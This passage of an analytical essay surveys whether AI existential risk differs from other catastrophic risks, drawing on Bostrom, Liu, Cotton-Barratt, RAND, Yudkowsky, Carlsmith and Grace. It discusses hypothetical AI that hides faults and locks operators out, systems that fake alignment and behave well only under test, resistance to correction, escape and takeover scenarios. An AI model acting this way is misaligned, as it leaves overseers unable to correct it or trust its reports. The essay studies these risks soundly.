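| 1: Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb at home | A model that anyone can download helps people make a deadly virus |
| 2a: Powerful actors gain by causing great harm | Whoever launches nuclear missiles first survives | AI can locate a rival's nuclear submarines |
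| 2b: Many actors each do a little harm | The climate is far more sensitive to emissions | Each firm replaces its staff, until people have little influence left |
| 0: Hidden danger | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | A system passes every known test and then turns on people |

Type 0 bears most directly on whether AI is a distinct problem. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. Before a test in 1954, American scientists calculated that a new bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more energy.

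Bostrom then imagines that the earlier calculation had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that scientists needed ten more years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A disaster would have been partly a failure of cooperation. Bostrom therefore counts a case as Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they mistakenly believed the benefits justified the risk.

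The same test can show whether an AI disaster came from rivalry or from a lack of knowledge. Suppose AI developers could all have made a binding agreement with one another. If they would then have held back the dangerous system, rivalry was to blame. If they would still have released it because every test suggested it was safe, they lacked knowledge that no treaty could have given them. With such an agreement, the directors of the grid company would probably have given their testers the extra three months, so rivalry was at least part of the cause. Whether the testers would have found the fault in that time depends on how good their tests were.

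Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He thinks protection against Type 1 dangers would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. A world government could also help with Type 0 because, with no rival to fear, it could wait ten years. But it would still need researchers who could find out in that time whether the machine was safe.

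### Weaknesses as well as hazards

AI would probably carry out much of this surveillance, which creates dangers of its own. Liu, Lauta and Maas point out in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first appeared in 2018) that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a dictator find opponents. It might also reveal where a country keeps its nuclear weapons, and so weaken deterrence.

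Liu and his co-authors, who are legal scholars, think that researchers pay too much attention to single, spectacular events. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A *hazard* is an external source of danger. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and *exposure* is the extent and nature of the contact between the two. In the grid disaster, the hazard is software that hides faults. The grids are vulnerable because the software can override any manual controls their operators have, and they are exposed because they all run the same software. If half the countries had bought another system, the hazard would have reached only half the grids, even if nobody understood how the software worked.

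Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, and the grid could have all four kinds:

- *Ontological* vulnerabilities come from human nature or from our place in space and time. Operators can't react as fast as software.
- *Passive* ones exist because nobody acted. No regulator required manual controls.
- *Active* ones come from badly chosen action. A regulator might have paid the company for reporting few outages.
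- *Intentional* ones are deliberate. The company might have removed the manual controls to stop its customers from switching to a competitor.

An electricity regulator could correct most of these without knowing anything about neural networks, which is the main attraction of this view. The approach also draws attention to harms that would never be catastrophic alone. Liu and colleagues worry that automated cyberattacks, propaganda and unemployment could make the public so distrustful that governments pass rushed laws, or stop cooperating on pandemics and climate change as well as on AI. They consider work on controlling superintelligence necessary, but warn that a neat technical remedy, such as subsidies for AI safety research, may let politicians feel they have done enough.

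The approach has spread beyond AI. *What could go wrong?* reports that the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction used it in 2023 to identify hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. But the formula treats hazard and vulnerability as separate, and a capable AI system can create new vulnerabilities, as the grid software did when it locked the operators out. A regulator who counts the weak points before installation may therefore miss some.

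### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the end and ask what has to fail before a danger kills everyone. It has to get past *prevention*, which stops a catastrophe from starting, and *response*, which stops it from becoming global. The last layer is *resilience*, a word they use in a narrower sense than usual, for humanity's ability to avoid extinction after a global catastrophe. If *c*, *g* and *e* are the chances that a danger gets past each layer, given that it has passed the ones before, the probability of extinction is

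*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 20% chance of starting, a 10% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance of then killing everyone. The probability of extinction is 1 in 5,000. Suppose a hostile AI system has only a 2% chance of escaping control, but a 50% chance of getting past each of the later layers. The probability is then 1 in 200. The AI disaster is ten times less likely to start but 25 times more likely to end in extinction. (These figures are invented to show how the formula works.)

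Halving any one of the three chances halves the total, so a planner should look for the easiest one to halve. For a pandemic, shelters and isolated communities might do it, because a virus that travels with people may never reach them. For AI, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a system that rapidly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They call this an *agency risk* because the system is deliberately trying to reach everyone. It may anticipate the survivors' plans and search for hidden shelters, so shelters offer less protection than they would in a pandemic.

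This scenario is also hard to respond to, because the damage could grow enormously in a single step. When a danger is almost certain to break through a layer, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending the money on other layers. If response and resilience are both weak, that leaves prevention, which for a misaligned machine means alignment research or a decision not to build it. A general method thus gives a good argument for specialised research, but the argument depends on the scenario. If the damage from AI grew slowly, early detection and a quick response could achieve much more.

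The formula covers only extinction. It gives no weight to a permanent tyranny, or to gradual disempowerment in a world where everyone survives.

### Who creates the risks?

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects to blaming "humanity" for man-made risks. He has studied the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". He calls these groups "agents of doom" and names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. His institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes an earlier essay in which he traces these dangers to one source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

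Kemp's account fits the most advanced AI better than it fits climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies build the leading AI models, often working on them in private for months. If Kemp is right, governments know whom to inspect, and the remedy is to make those companies answer to the public. His account would also explain why a public that fears AI hasn't stopped it, since most people have no say in whether it is built.

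Kemp's and Bostrom's arguments would lead to opposite policies on state surveillance. Giving the state more power to watch people makes everyone safer if the main danger is a lone fanatic with a home laboratory, but it makes the state a larger threat if the main danger is unchecked power. AI raises both worries, because a few companies own the best models and anyone can download models that are only months behind.

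Oversight looks more promising than breaking up the powerful companies, which wouldn't necessarily help. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster was more likely with five teams than with two.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend the criticism to researchers, arguing that the field defines existential risk by values most people don't share and that its outlook suits elites who contribute to the danger. The criticism has some merit for AI, since the leading companies do much of the safety research on their own products. But making a laboratory open and democratic wouldn't supply the knowledge it lacks, and it could still have trained the agent that went to the coin's old spot.

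### An assessment for the US government

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared the six hazards Congress had named. They summarised the unclassified literature on each hazard's likelihood, consequences, causes and likely trend over the next decade. They then sorted the remedies by whether they make an event less likely, interrupt how it causes harm, reduce its severity, or help people respond and recover.

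| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of asteroids |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on their global effects |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
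| Severe pandemic | Rising, with no single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | No estimate | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues think AI differs from the other five risks because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol on a fire, since it makes other dangers worse. They describe three ways AI could help cause a nuclear war. It might launch a weapon itself, which they consider the least likely, give a false warning that leads a commander to retaliate, or convince a government that a first strike could destroy all of an enemy's missiles. For pandemics, they note that AI could spread dangerous knowledge, but an attacker would still need the equipment to make a pathogen. Their view, similar to that of Liu and colleagues, is that whether AI's disruption of economies and infrastructure becomes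 a global catastrophe depends on how weak and interconnected those systems are, not on AI having revolutionary capabilities.

Willis and colleagues give no probability for an AI catastrophe because they consider the risk *deeply uncertain*, meaning that experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the relevant causes interact, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. They cite surveys of AI researchers, including one from 2022 in which the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, but they treat these figures as opinions.

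They were more definite about AI taking over from humanity, finding no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years and calling such scenarios thought exercises. But a lack of evidence in a literature review could mean either that researchers have ruled out a danger or that they have barely studied it. The evidence has also changed since 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI escaping the limits set by humans is no longer only a thought exercise, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world.

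Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from every other hazard, such as food reserves and evacuation, but for AI they call this "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. This fits badly with their own account. If AI does its damage mainly by making nuclear wars and pandemics more likely, then whatever helps people recover from those disasters will also help when AI played a part in causing them. Elsewhere, they recommend general resilience because it protects against surprises. By contrast, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

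Private organisations have since surveyed the dangers themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) agrees that AI worsens existing cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) puts military AI beside climate change and weapons of mass destruction, and calls for international cooperation on all of them. But a study described in *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* ranks AI above solar storms, supervolcanoes and pandemics, as probably the greatest danger and the hardest to predict. Experts who group AI with other hazards evidently still have to judge the size of its risk separately, and they disagree about it.

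### Which measures serve several risks?

The most widely useful measures work regardless of what caused the damage. Food reserves feed people after a nuclear war, a volcanic winter or a cyberattack on ports. Manual controls protect a power grid from hackers and from its own software. A company that refuses to make dangerous DNA to order can stop a terrorist who got the design from a chatbot or a textbook. Reliable communication between rival governments can help them recognise a false alarm from a radar or an AI system.

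Better collective decisions might help with an even wider range of risks. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare them to a tightrope walker's pole, which steadies the walker whatever the disturbance. They cite experiments in which small groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. Performance depended more on how members worked together, such as whether they spoke for roughly equal amounts of time, than on how clever each member was.

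Governments could use these findings in the committees that would handle a pandemic or an AI emergency. But the findings come from small groups solving puzzles, which differ greatly from ministries in a crisis. Yang and Sandberg also point out that catastrophes are hard to forecast because they are unprecedented or provide very little data. Even a well-run committee can weigh the evidence on whether an AI system is safe only after someone has produced it.

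The shared measures therefore help most where AI amplifies a familiar danger, and least where an AI system resists correction. Food reserves would keep people alive after the grid disaster, but they wouldn't return control to the operators. An inspector trained to look for general weaknesses would ask whether each grid could run without its software, but couldn't tell from that training whether the software was reporting its faults honestly.

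Other hazards have gaps of this kind too. A spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid is useless against a pandemic, and Willis and colleagues accept that some dangers need their own defences. So the need for specialised research doesn't separate AI from other catastrophic risks. But engineers who want to deflect an asteroid know what they have to achieve, and they can calculate its path without worrying that it will change course to avoid them.

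## The view that AI is a new kind of problem

People who see AI as a new kind of problem think that a capable enough machine, unlike an asteroid, might resist people's efforts to stop it. They also think nobody yet knows how to build one that wouldn't. Many of them agree that AI companies are reckless and governments slow, but they expect that even careful companies under good governments would face the same problem.

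Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early case for this view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a book that also covers asteroids, nuclear war and accidents in physics experiments, so he had to explain how AI differs from those risks.

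One difference between AI and other risks is the evidence available. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that astronomers have statistics on asteroid strikes, and that physicists can use well-tested theories to rule out some accidents. AI researchers have neither, which he thought made AI more worrying. This lack of evidence is a reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large.

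Yudkowsky also thought that people would misjudge AI because they predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works well among humans, whose brains share a basic design, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Today's language models are less alien than this suggests, because they learn from human writing and usually understand what people mean, though they may not act on that understanding.

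### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must take part. A *unanimous* strategy fails if even one small group defects. A *majority* strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries, and usually takes decades. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to do a particular task. He generally prefers local strategies, since raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

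Which of these could work for AI depends on how powerful a single system can become. Yudkowsky calls a system "Friendly" if its aims are safe for people, and he describes four possibilities:

| What AI turns out to be like | What could work |
|---|---|
| The first system can't cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of friendly systems can protect people from a few hostile ones | A majority strategy, such as penalties for developers whose systems do damage |
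| The first system can't cause a global catastrophe, and one friendly system plus human institutions can hold off any number of hostile ones | An easy local strategy |
| The first system past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity if it is friendly | A hard local strategy, in which somebody builds a friendly system on the first try |
| One hostile system can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no system can stop people from building more | Only a unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible |

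He compares the last case to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new system had a 2% chance of being the fatal one, the chance of disaster would pass 50% with the 35th system.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the third case was the most likely. He also argued that people can't choose which case they are in, any more than they can choose the speed of light. He is right that a legislature can't make a technology less powerful by voting on it. But his claim is too strong, because the damage a hostile system can do depends partly on what people connect it to and how well they protect their laboratories and networks.

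The fourth case also covers Bostrom's imaginary bomb that anyone could make at home, so it isn't peculiar to AI. The third case is more unusual. A nuclear weapon can protect a city from another only by threatening retaliation, whereas a friendly AI might actively stop hostile ones. On this account AI is both the danger and the best defence, so Yudkowsky cared more about how people build it than about how many of them try.

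### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later set out the argument so that readers could check each part. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070, assuming that the ones before it held:

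| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
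| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The second premise is mainly about human conduct and the third mainly about engineering. The total would fall to 1.3% if treaties cut the second from 80% to 20%, or if alignment research cut the third from 40% to 10%. A government therefore can't use the multiplication alone to decide which of the two to work on. It would also need to know which estimate it could reduce more easily.

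Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the same institute, are far more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, at least for superintelligence built with methods like today's. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, pointing out that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain, and that severe disruption is much easier to establish than extinction. Four steps most distinguish AI from other dangers.

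### Goals that nobody wrote down

Engineers write the rules of an ordinary program and can read them afterwards. With a modern AI system, developers choose a training method, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers grow such systems rather than craft them. Developers can look up any of the numbers, but this doesn't tell them what aims, if any, the system has acquired.

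Yudkowsky compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, yet most people use contraception. A commenter on the newsletter Astral Codex Ten points out that few men donate to sperm banks on a massive scale. People can understand what evolution selected for without wanting it. A machine might similarly understand its developers' intentions and pursue something else.

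The analogy is limited because developers, unlike evolution, can look at their results, notice a problem and start again. They can also reward the behaviour they want directly. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, therefore doubts that trained goals must end up far from the intended ones. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) discusses Yudkowsky's argument that if developers left out just one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, the resulting future might be worthless. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but that although a child drawing from memory might leave it out, systems trained on many photographs hardly ever do.

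Grace adds that people's values already differ, so a machine needn't match anyone's exactly, but nobody knows how close is close enough. The main exception to her optimism is the case where training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended goal. Its real goal could then be almost anything. Unlike a missing nose in a picture, which anyone can see, a wrong goal may not show in the system's behaviour until much later.

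Opaque goals alone don't make AI a new kind of problem, because markets have them too. Nobody writes down what an economy will reward, and a badly designed bonus scheme can give a company aims that its directors never chose. Pathogens pose a similar problem to some extent, since biologists can read a virus's entire genome without being able to predict how it will spread. Nuclear weapons don't, because physicists know what a bomb is for and how it works, even though they have miscalculated the power of one.

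### Why a system might resist correction

Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present aim and has plenty of resources. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. In the grid disaster, manual control by the operators would have exposed the hidden faults and raised the number of reported outages. The software kept that number low by locking the operators out. It didn't need to hate people or want to survive for its own sake to do this. In a well-known line, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms" that it could use for something else.

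Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this leads to a takeover. She would find it easier to pursue a good romance if she controlled the universe, but taking control would be too difficult to be worth considering. It may be easier for an AI, but her critics have to show that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile. She also argues that many goals are short-term. Someone who wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to save money for better chess lessons.

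She also questions whether useful systems must pursue their goals so relentlessly. A robot could tidy a house by following thousands of simple rules, without looking for new ways to keep it tidy. Businesses might prefer such systems, as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

These objections give stronger reasons to doubt that a system would seize the world than to expect that it would accept correction. Blocking one change to a setting may take far less effort than conquest, and it would serve the grid software's goal even if that goal covered only tonight's figures. But resisting one operator for one night is much easier than resisting humanity permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar middle position, accepting that power can be useful for many goals but denying that every capable system must seek it.

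Nuclear weapons don't resist efforts to control them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can't plan against a drug that chemists haven't invented yet. Companies come much closer to planned resistance, since they lobby against regulation, move abroad to avoid it and sometimes hide evidence.

### Good behaviour under test

Suppose an AI system has an aim that its developers would remove if they knew about it, and it can tell when they are testing it. Its best strategy is to behave well until they can no longer correct it. An honest system would also behave well, so the test may not distinguish the two.

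Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their system has a hidden aim. If such a system would pass their test as reliably as an honest one, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the test would catch half of the systems with hidden aims and never fail an honest one, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. Repeating the first test a thousand times would still leave the chance at 10%, so the developers would need a better kind of test to learn more.

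A system can also pass a test without deceiving anyone, as the coin-seeking agent did. Yudkowsky's chapter discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value human happiness, partly by recognising smiles. A weak machine trained this way could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful enough one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the criticism didn't apply to this kind of training in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with a newer one. The example still shows why Yudkowsky maintained in *What I Think, If Not Why* that testing can't guarantee a system's values. Developers can't safely reproduce the most important change, from weak to powerful, in a test.

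Even some of his critics accept this part. One critic, in a point-by-point reply on the economics site Econlib, agrees that a system could hide its real aims from its programmers until it was nearly certain of victory. In later experiments, models have behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test.

A warhead can't distinguish a test from a war, and a virus can spread before anyone has symptoms but can't detect when doctors are watching. Companies, however, have cheated by making their products behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. Outside researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

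People at Volkswagen knew about the emissions cheating and could have reported it, and investigators could find the relevant instructions in the software. If an AI system learned to cheat during training, there might be no employee who knew and no readable instruction to find. This difference between AI and companies is clearer than any difference in how opaque their goals are or how much they resist correction.

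### Only one chance

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft. But if an AI system able to overpower humanity has the wrong aims, nobody may be left to study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and must then hope that their methods still work on the first system strong enough to do so.

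Yudkowsky's original argument relied heavily on speed. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, and he calculated that a brain a million times faster was physically possible. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He also expected AI to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier.

He illustrated the second point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. As in Sornette's model of book sales, growth depended on how many further events each event caused on average. Below 1, the reaction died out. The team added layers of uranium and graphite at a steady pace until the number reached 1.0006. According to Yudkowsky's chapter, one generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second, so there were about 1,200 generations in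 two minutes. Since 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2, the reaction doubled every two minutes. If a few neutrons had not emerged late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Steady work can thus lead to a sudden change. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting which model will be the first that they can't control.

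The reply on Econlib rejects the idea of rapid gains in capability, siding with the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject. Grace points out that feedback can be slow, since technology has been helping people to improve technology for centuries. One of Yudkowsky's examples also counts somewhat against him. He imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, ordered custom DNA by post, persuaded someone to mix the samples and had microscopic machines about a week later. AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but no such machines have followed. He offered the story only as an illustration, but it shows that much practical work may remain after an AI has solved the scientific problem.

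The argument doesn't depend entirely on speed, however. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the whole volume in *Book review* (2008), finds some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible, but notes that Yudkowsky's argument requires only a large advantage for whoever gets there first. A system might gain that advantage over two years instead of a week.

Slower progress would still make the problem easier, because developers would see smaller failures first. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such failure, and people can study it. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so developers have to learn from earlier systems. How well that works depends on how closely the first system capable of causing such a catastrophe resembles them. Developers get useful practice if each generation differs only a little from the last, but that practice may mislead them if one generation can suddenly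 do much more or starts to recognise its tests.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky recommends preparing for sudden progress anyway, because the same preparations will also work if progress is gradual. This is persuasive when the preparation is research, but less so when it means giving up a useful technology for decades, which would be a great loss if progress turns out to be gradual.

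Physicists faced a risk that allowed only one chance when they wondered whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Once they had ruled it out, governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests and learned from them. Nobody can recall a virus after it escapes, but every past pandemic has left survivors who could develop defences. Societies also recovered from the crash of 1929. If AI allows only one chance, that separates it from almost everything else people have had to regulate. Of the claims that AI is a new kind of problem, this is the hardest to find direct evidence for.

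### What a careful world government would lack

Markets and companies share some of these features with AI, and a few weapons might share the last one. The view that AI is a new kind of problem depends on a single system having all of them and being able to outwit the people in charge of it.

Bostrom's world government could wait ten years for its scientists. Suppose it allows fifty years for building a superintelligent machine, and its engineers report every fault honestly. It would still need a way to give the machine the right aims, and a way to check that the machine has them even if it tries to deceive its engineers.

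Yudkowsky thinks people who train neural networks and expect them to be friendly are closer to alchemists than to civil engineers. Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand and add a margin of safety. Alchemists mixed chemicals and hoped for gold, and even a patient, well-governed guild of them would have failed, because no chemical reaction turns lead into gold.

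The government could also choose not to build the machine. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly as long as people know that they don't know, and that the disaster comes when they wrongly believe they have succeeded. So even if the argument is right that good conduct can't make such a machine safe, good conduct might still prevent the disaster.

Yudkowsky also had little faith in institutions. In 2008 he argued that if future minds were as foolish and as wise as those in the history books, humanity would eventually fail to prevent a catastrophe, because it would have to keep every catastrophic risk near zero for a very long time. He hoped that a friendly superintelligence would do better. He argued for treating AI as a technical problem partly because he thought it unwise to rely on people to behave well.

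### Research or a ban

Some people who accept the argument conclude that the world needs much more alignment research, while others conclude that it needs a ban. In 2008 Yudkowsky belonged to the first group. He thought that halting a technology usually required everyone to agree, which was impossible, while a small, talented team might solve the technical problem. He also doubted that regulators could find anything to control, because the materials for a nuclear bomb are rare but computers were already in watches, telephones and dishwashers. He thought that knowledge was the only thing missing for dangerous AI. He wouldn't have supported limits on supercomputers for AI research, because the benefit was uncertain and the whole field would have fought them.

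By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for an international ban on building superintelligence. They think that alignment research is too far behind, and that more money won't fix this in time because researchers can't safely test a solution on a system powerful enough to matter. A ban also looks more practical than it once did, because developers now train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that inspectors could find. Yudkowsky and Soares would put these data centres under international monitoring. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten rejects the objection that this is hopeless, since the same reasoning would rule out every arms-control treaty, and many exist.

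Yudkowsky's 2008 warning that yesterday's supercomputer becomes tomorrow's laptop still applies, as much to a ban as to other kinds of nonproliferation. A ban needs at least most countries to cooperate, and nearly all of them if one country with enough chips could ruin it.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) observe in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that most proposals explain how to make one particular AI safe, but not how to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. A safe AI built by one laboratory protects everybody only if other laboratories copy the method or the safe AI can restrain unsafe ones.

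The choice between the two depends mainly on three things: how hard alignment is, how long a ban could last, and whether researchers could make progress during it. People who think alignment is moderately hard can hope to solve it while companies continue to build AI. Those who think it is extremely hard need a long delay, so they often propose political remedies such as a ban, even though they see the problem as technical and may want to use the time for research.

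### The argument applied to corporations

Grace's most general objection is that the argument proves too much. She takes the standard case for AI risk and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goal, and a company that maximised revenue without limit would do terrible harm. Corporations also have far more brainpower than any one person. By this reasoning they should have seized control of the future. They do cause serious problems, but most people think that governments and other organisations can contain them.

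*Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, makes the related but more hopeful claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence. On this view, civilisation combines its members' abilities and serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation.

Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, that they may not be smart enough, and that they may not pursue their goals consistently enough. She responds that anyone who relies on such differences between corporations and AI must make them part of the argument about AI. She is right, because capability, a goal and imperfect alignment are not enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Carlsmith's version of the argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it includes a separate premise that a failure will grow until all of humanity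 loses power. He thinks this premise is more likely to be false than true.

#### Dependence on human staff

The reply with the most history behind it is that a company needs people to carry out its plans. If a plan would kill everyone, the employees and their families would die too, and the employees can refuse, resign or call the police. The East India Company shows both how far a firm can go and what limits it. It ruled much of India with its own army, but many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the next year.

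An AI system can't suffer a mutiny in quite this way, but it currently depends on people even more than a company does. They supply its electricity, repair its hardware and make its chips. The reply shows that AI could become more dangerous than corporations if machines come to do most of the work it relies on. Until then, a hostile system would have to deceive, pay or threaten people.

#### Copying

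Grace doubts that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person could outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians, working on it. But von Neumann was one person, and anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program. If 100,000 copies of a system each thought ten times as fast as a person, they could do a year of the project's thinking in about five weeks.

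Copies of an AI would still have to wait for materials such as uranium, and they need computing power to run. Grace rightly says that the total amount of AI labour, and the share of it that serves the AI's own ends, matter more than how clever one system is. Copying does add a danger that companies mostly lack, because identical copies are likely to share the same fault, while a firm's employees have different values and one of them may object to a crime.

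#### Speed

Companies and their regulators both make decisions in meetings, which gives governments a reasonable chance to keep up. Software can act before either has time to meet, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. But factories, experiments and court cases don't speed up to match. Speed therefore sets AI apart most clearly in activities that take place inside computers, such as hacking and finance, and least in those that require building something.

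#### Limits of what a firm can do

Adding staff helps much more with work that people can divide than with a problem that one mind has to grasp as a whole. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. So a corporation may be much more productive than its best employee without being much more intelligent, while a superintelligent machine would be much more productive and much more intelligent than any person.

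Grace questions how much power intelligence gives. Very clever people earn somewhat more than average but don't run the world, and elephants don't rule gnats despite being smarter. Money, allies and legal rights matter too, and people can deny these to machines. Against this, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom that used modestly better ships, guns and navigation to force trading concessions from much larger states in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. A moderate advantage in the right area can have large effects. But Portugal didn't conquer the world, and its rivals eventually acquired similar ships.

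Together, the replies defeat the claim that the history of corporations shows that AI is safe. But they don't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, because each reply depends on how capable, numerous and independent of people AI systems become. Grace herself concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

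The reply about human staff also gives a reason to worry about corporations. A company that replaced its workers with AI would lose the main restraint that has kept firms from doing worse, which is that workers can refuse, even if the AI had no hidden aim. A regulator could monitor this by asking how much of the company's work would stop if people refused to do it, without first determining the AI's aims.

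## Whether better human conduct would be enough

People who hold the five views mostly agree that human mistakes would contribute to an AI disaster, but they disagree about whether correcting those mistakes would be enough to prevent one. Those who think it would be enough can leave AI to the regulators, managers and diplomats who already deal with carelessness and greed, while the others will want researchers to learn things about AI systems that even the most careful developer doesn't know today.

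### The argument from human frailty

Several critics of the debate about existential risk have said in the press that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues turned such remarks into an argument with numbered steps, though no single critic need accept all of it. By *human frailty* they mean any ordinary human limitation, such as inattention, ignorance, bad reasoning or recklessness, and they include the failings of whole organisations. The argument goes as follows:

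1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes to it.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties that matter.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever the existential risk from AI.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, they have little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

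The conclusion is that they have little need to spend much on such studies. The fourth step is easy to accept, because a company whose staff report faults promptly will have fewer accidents of every kind. The first and last steps are harder to defend.

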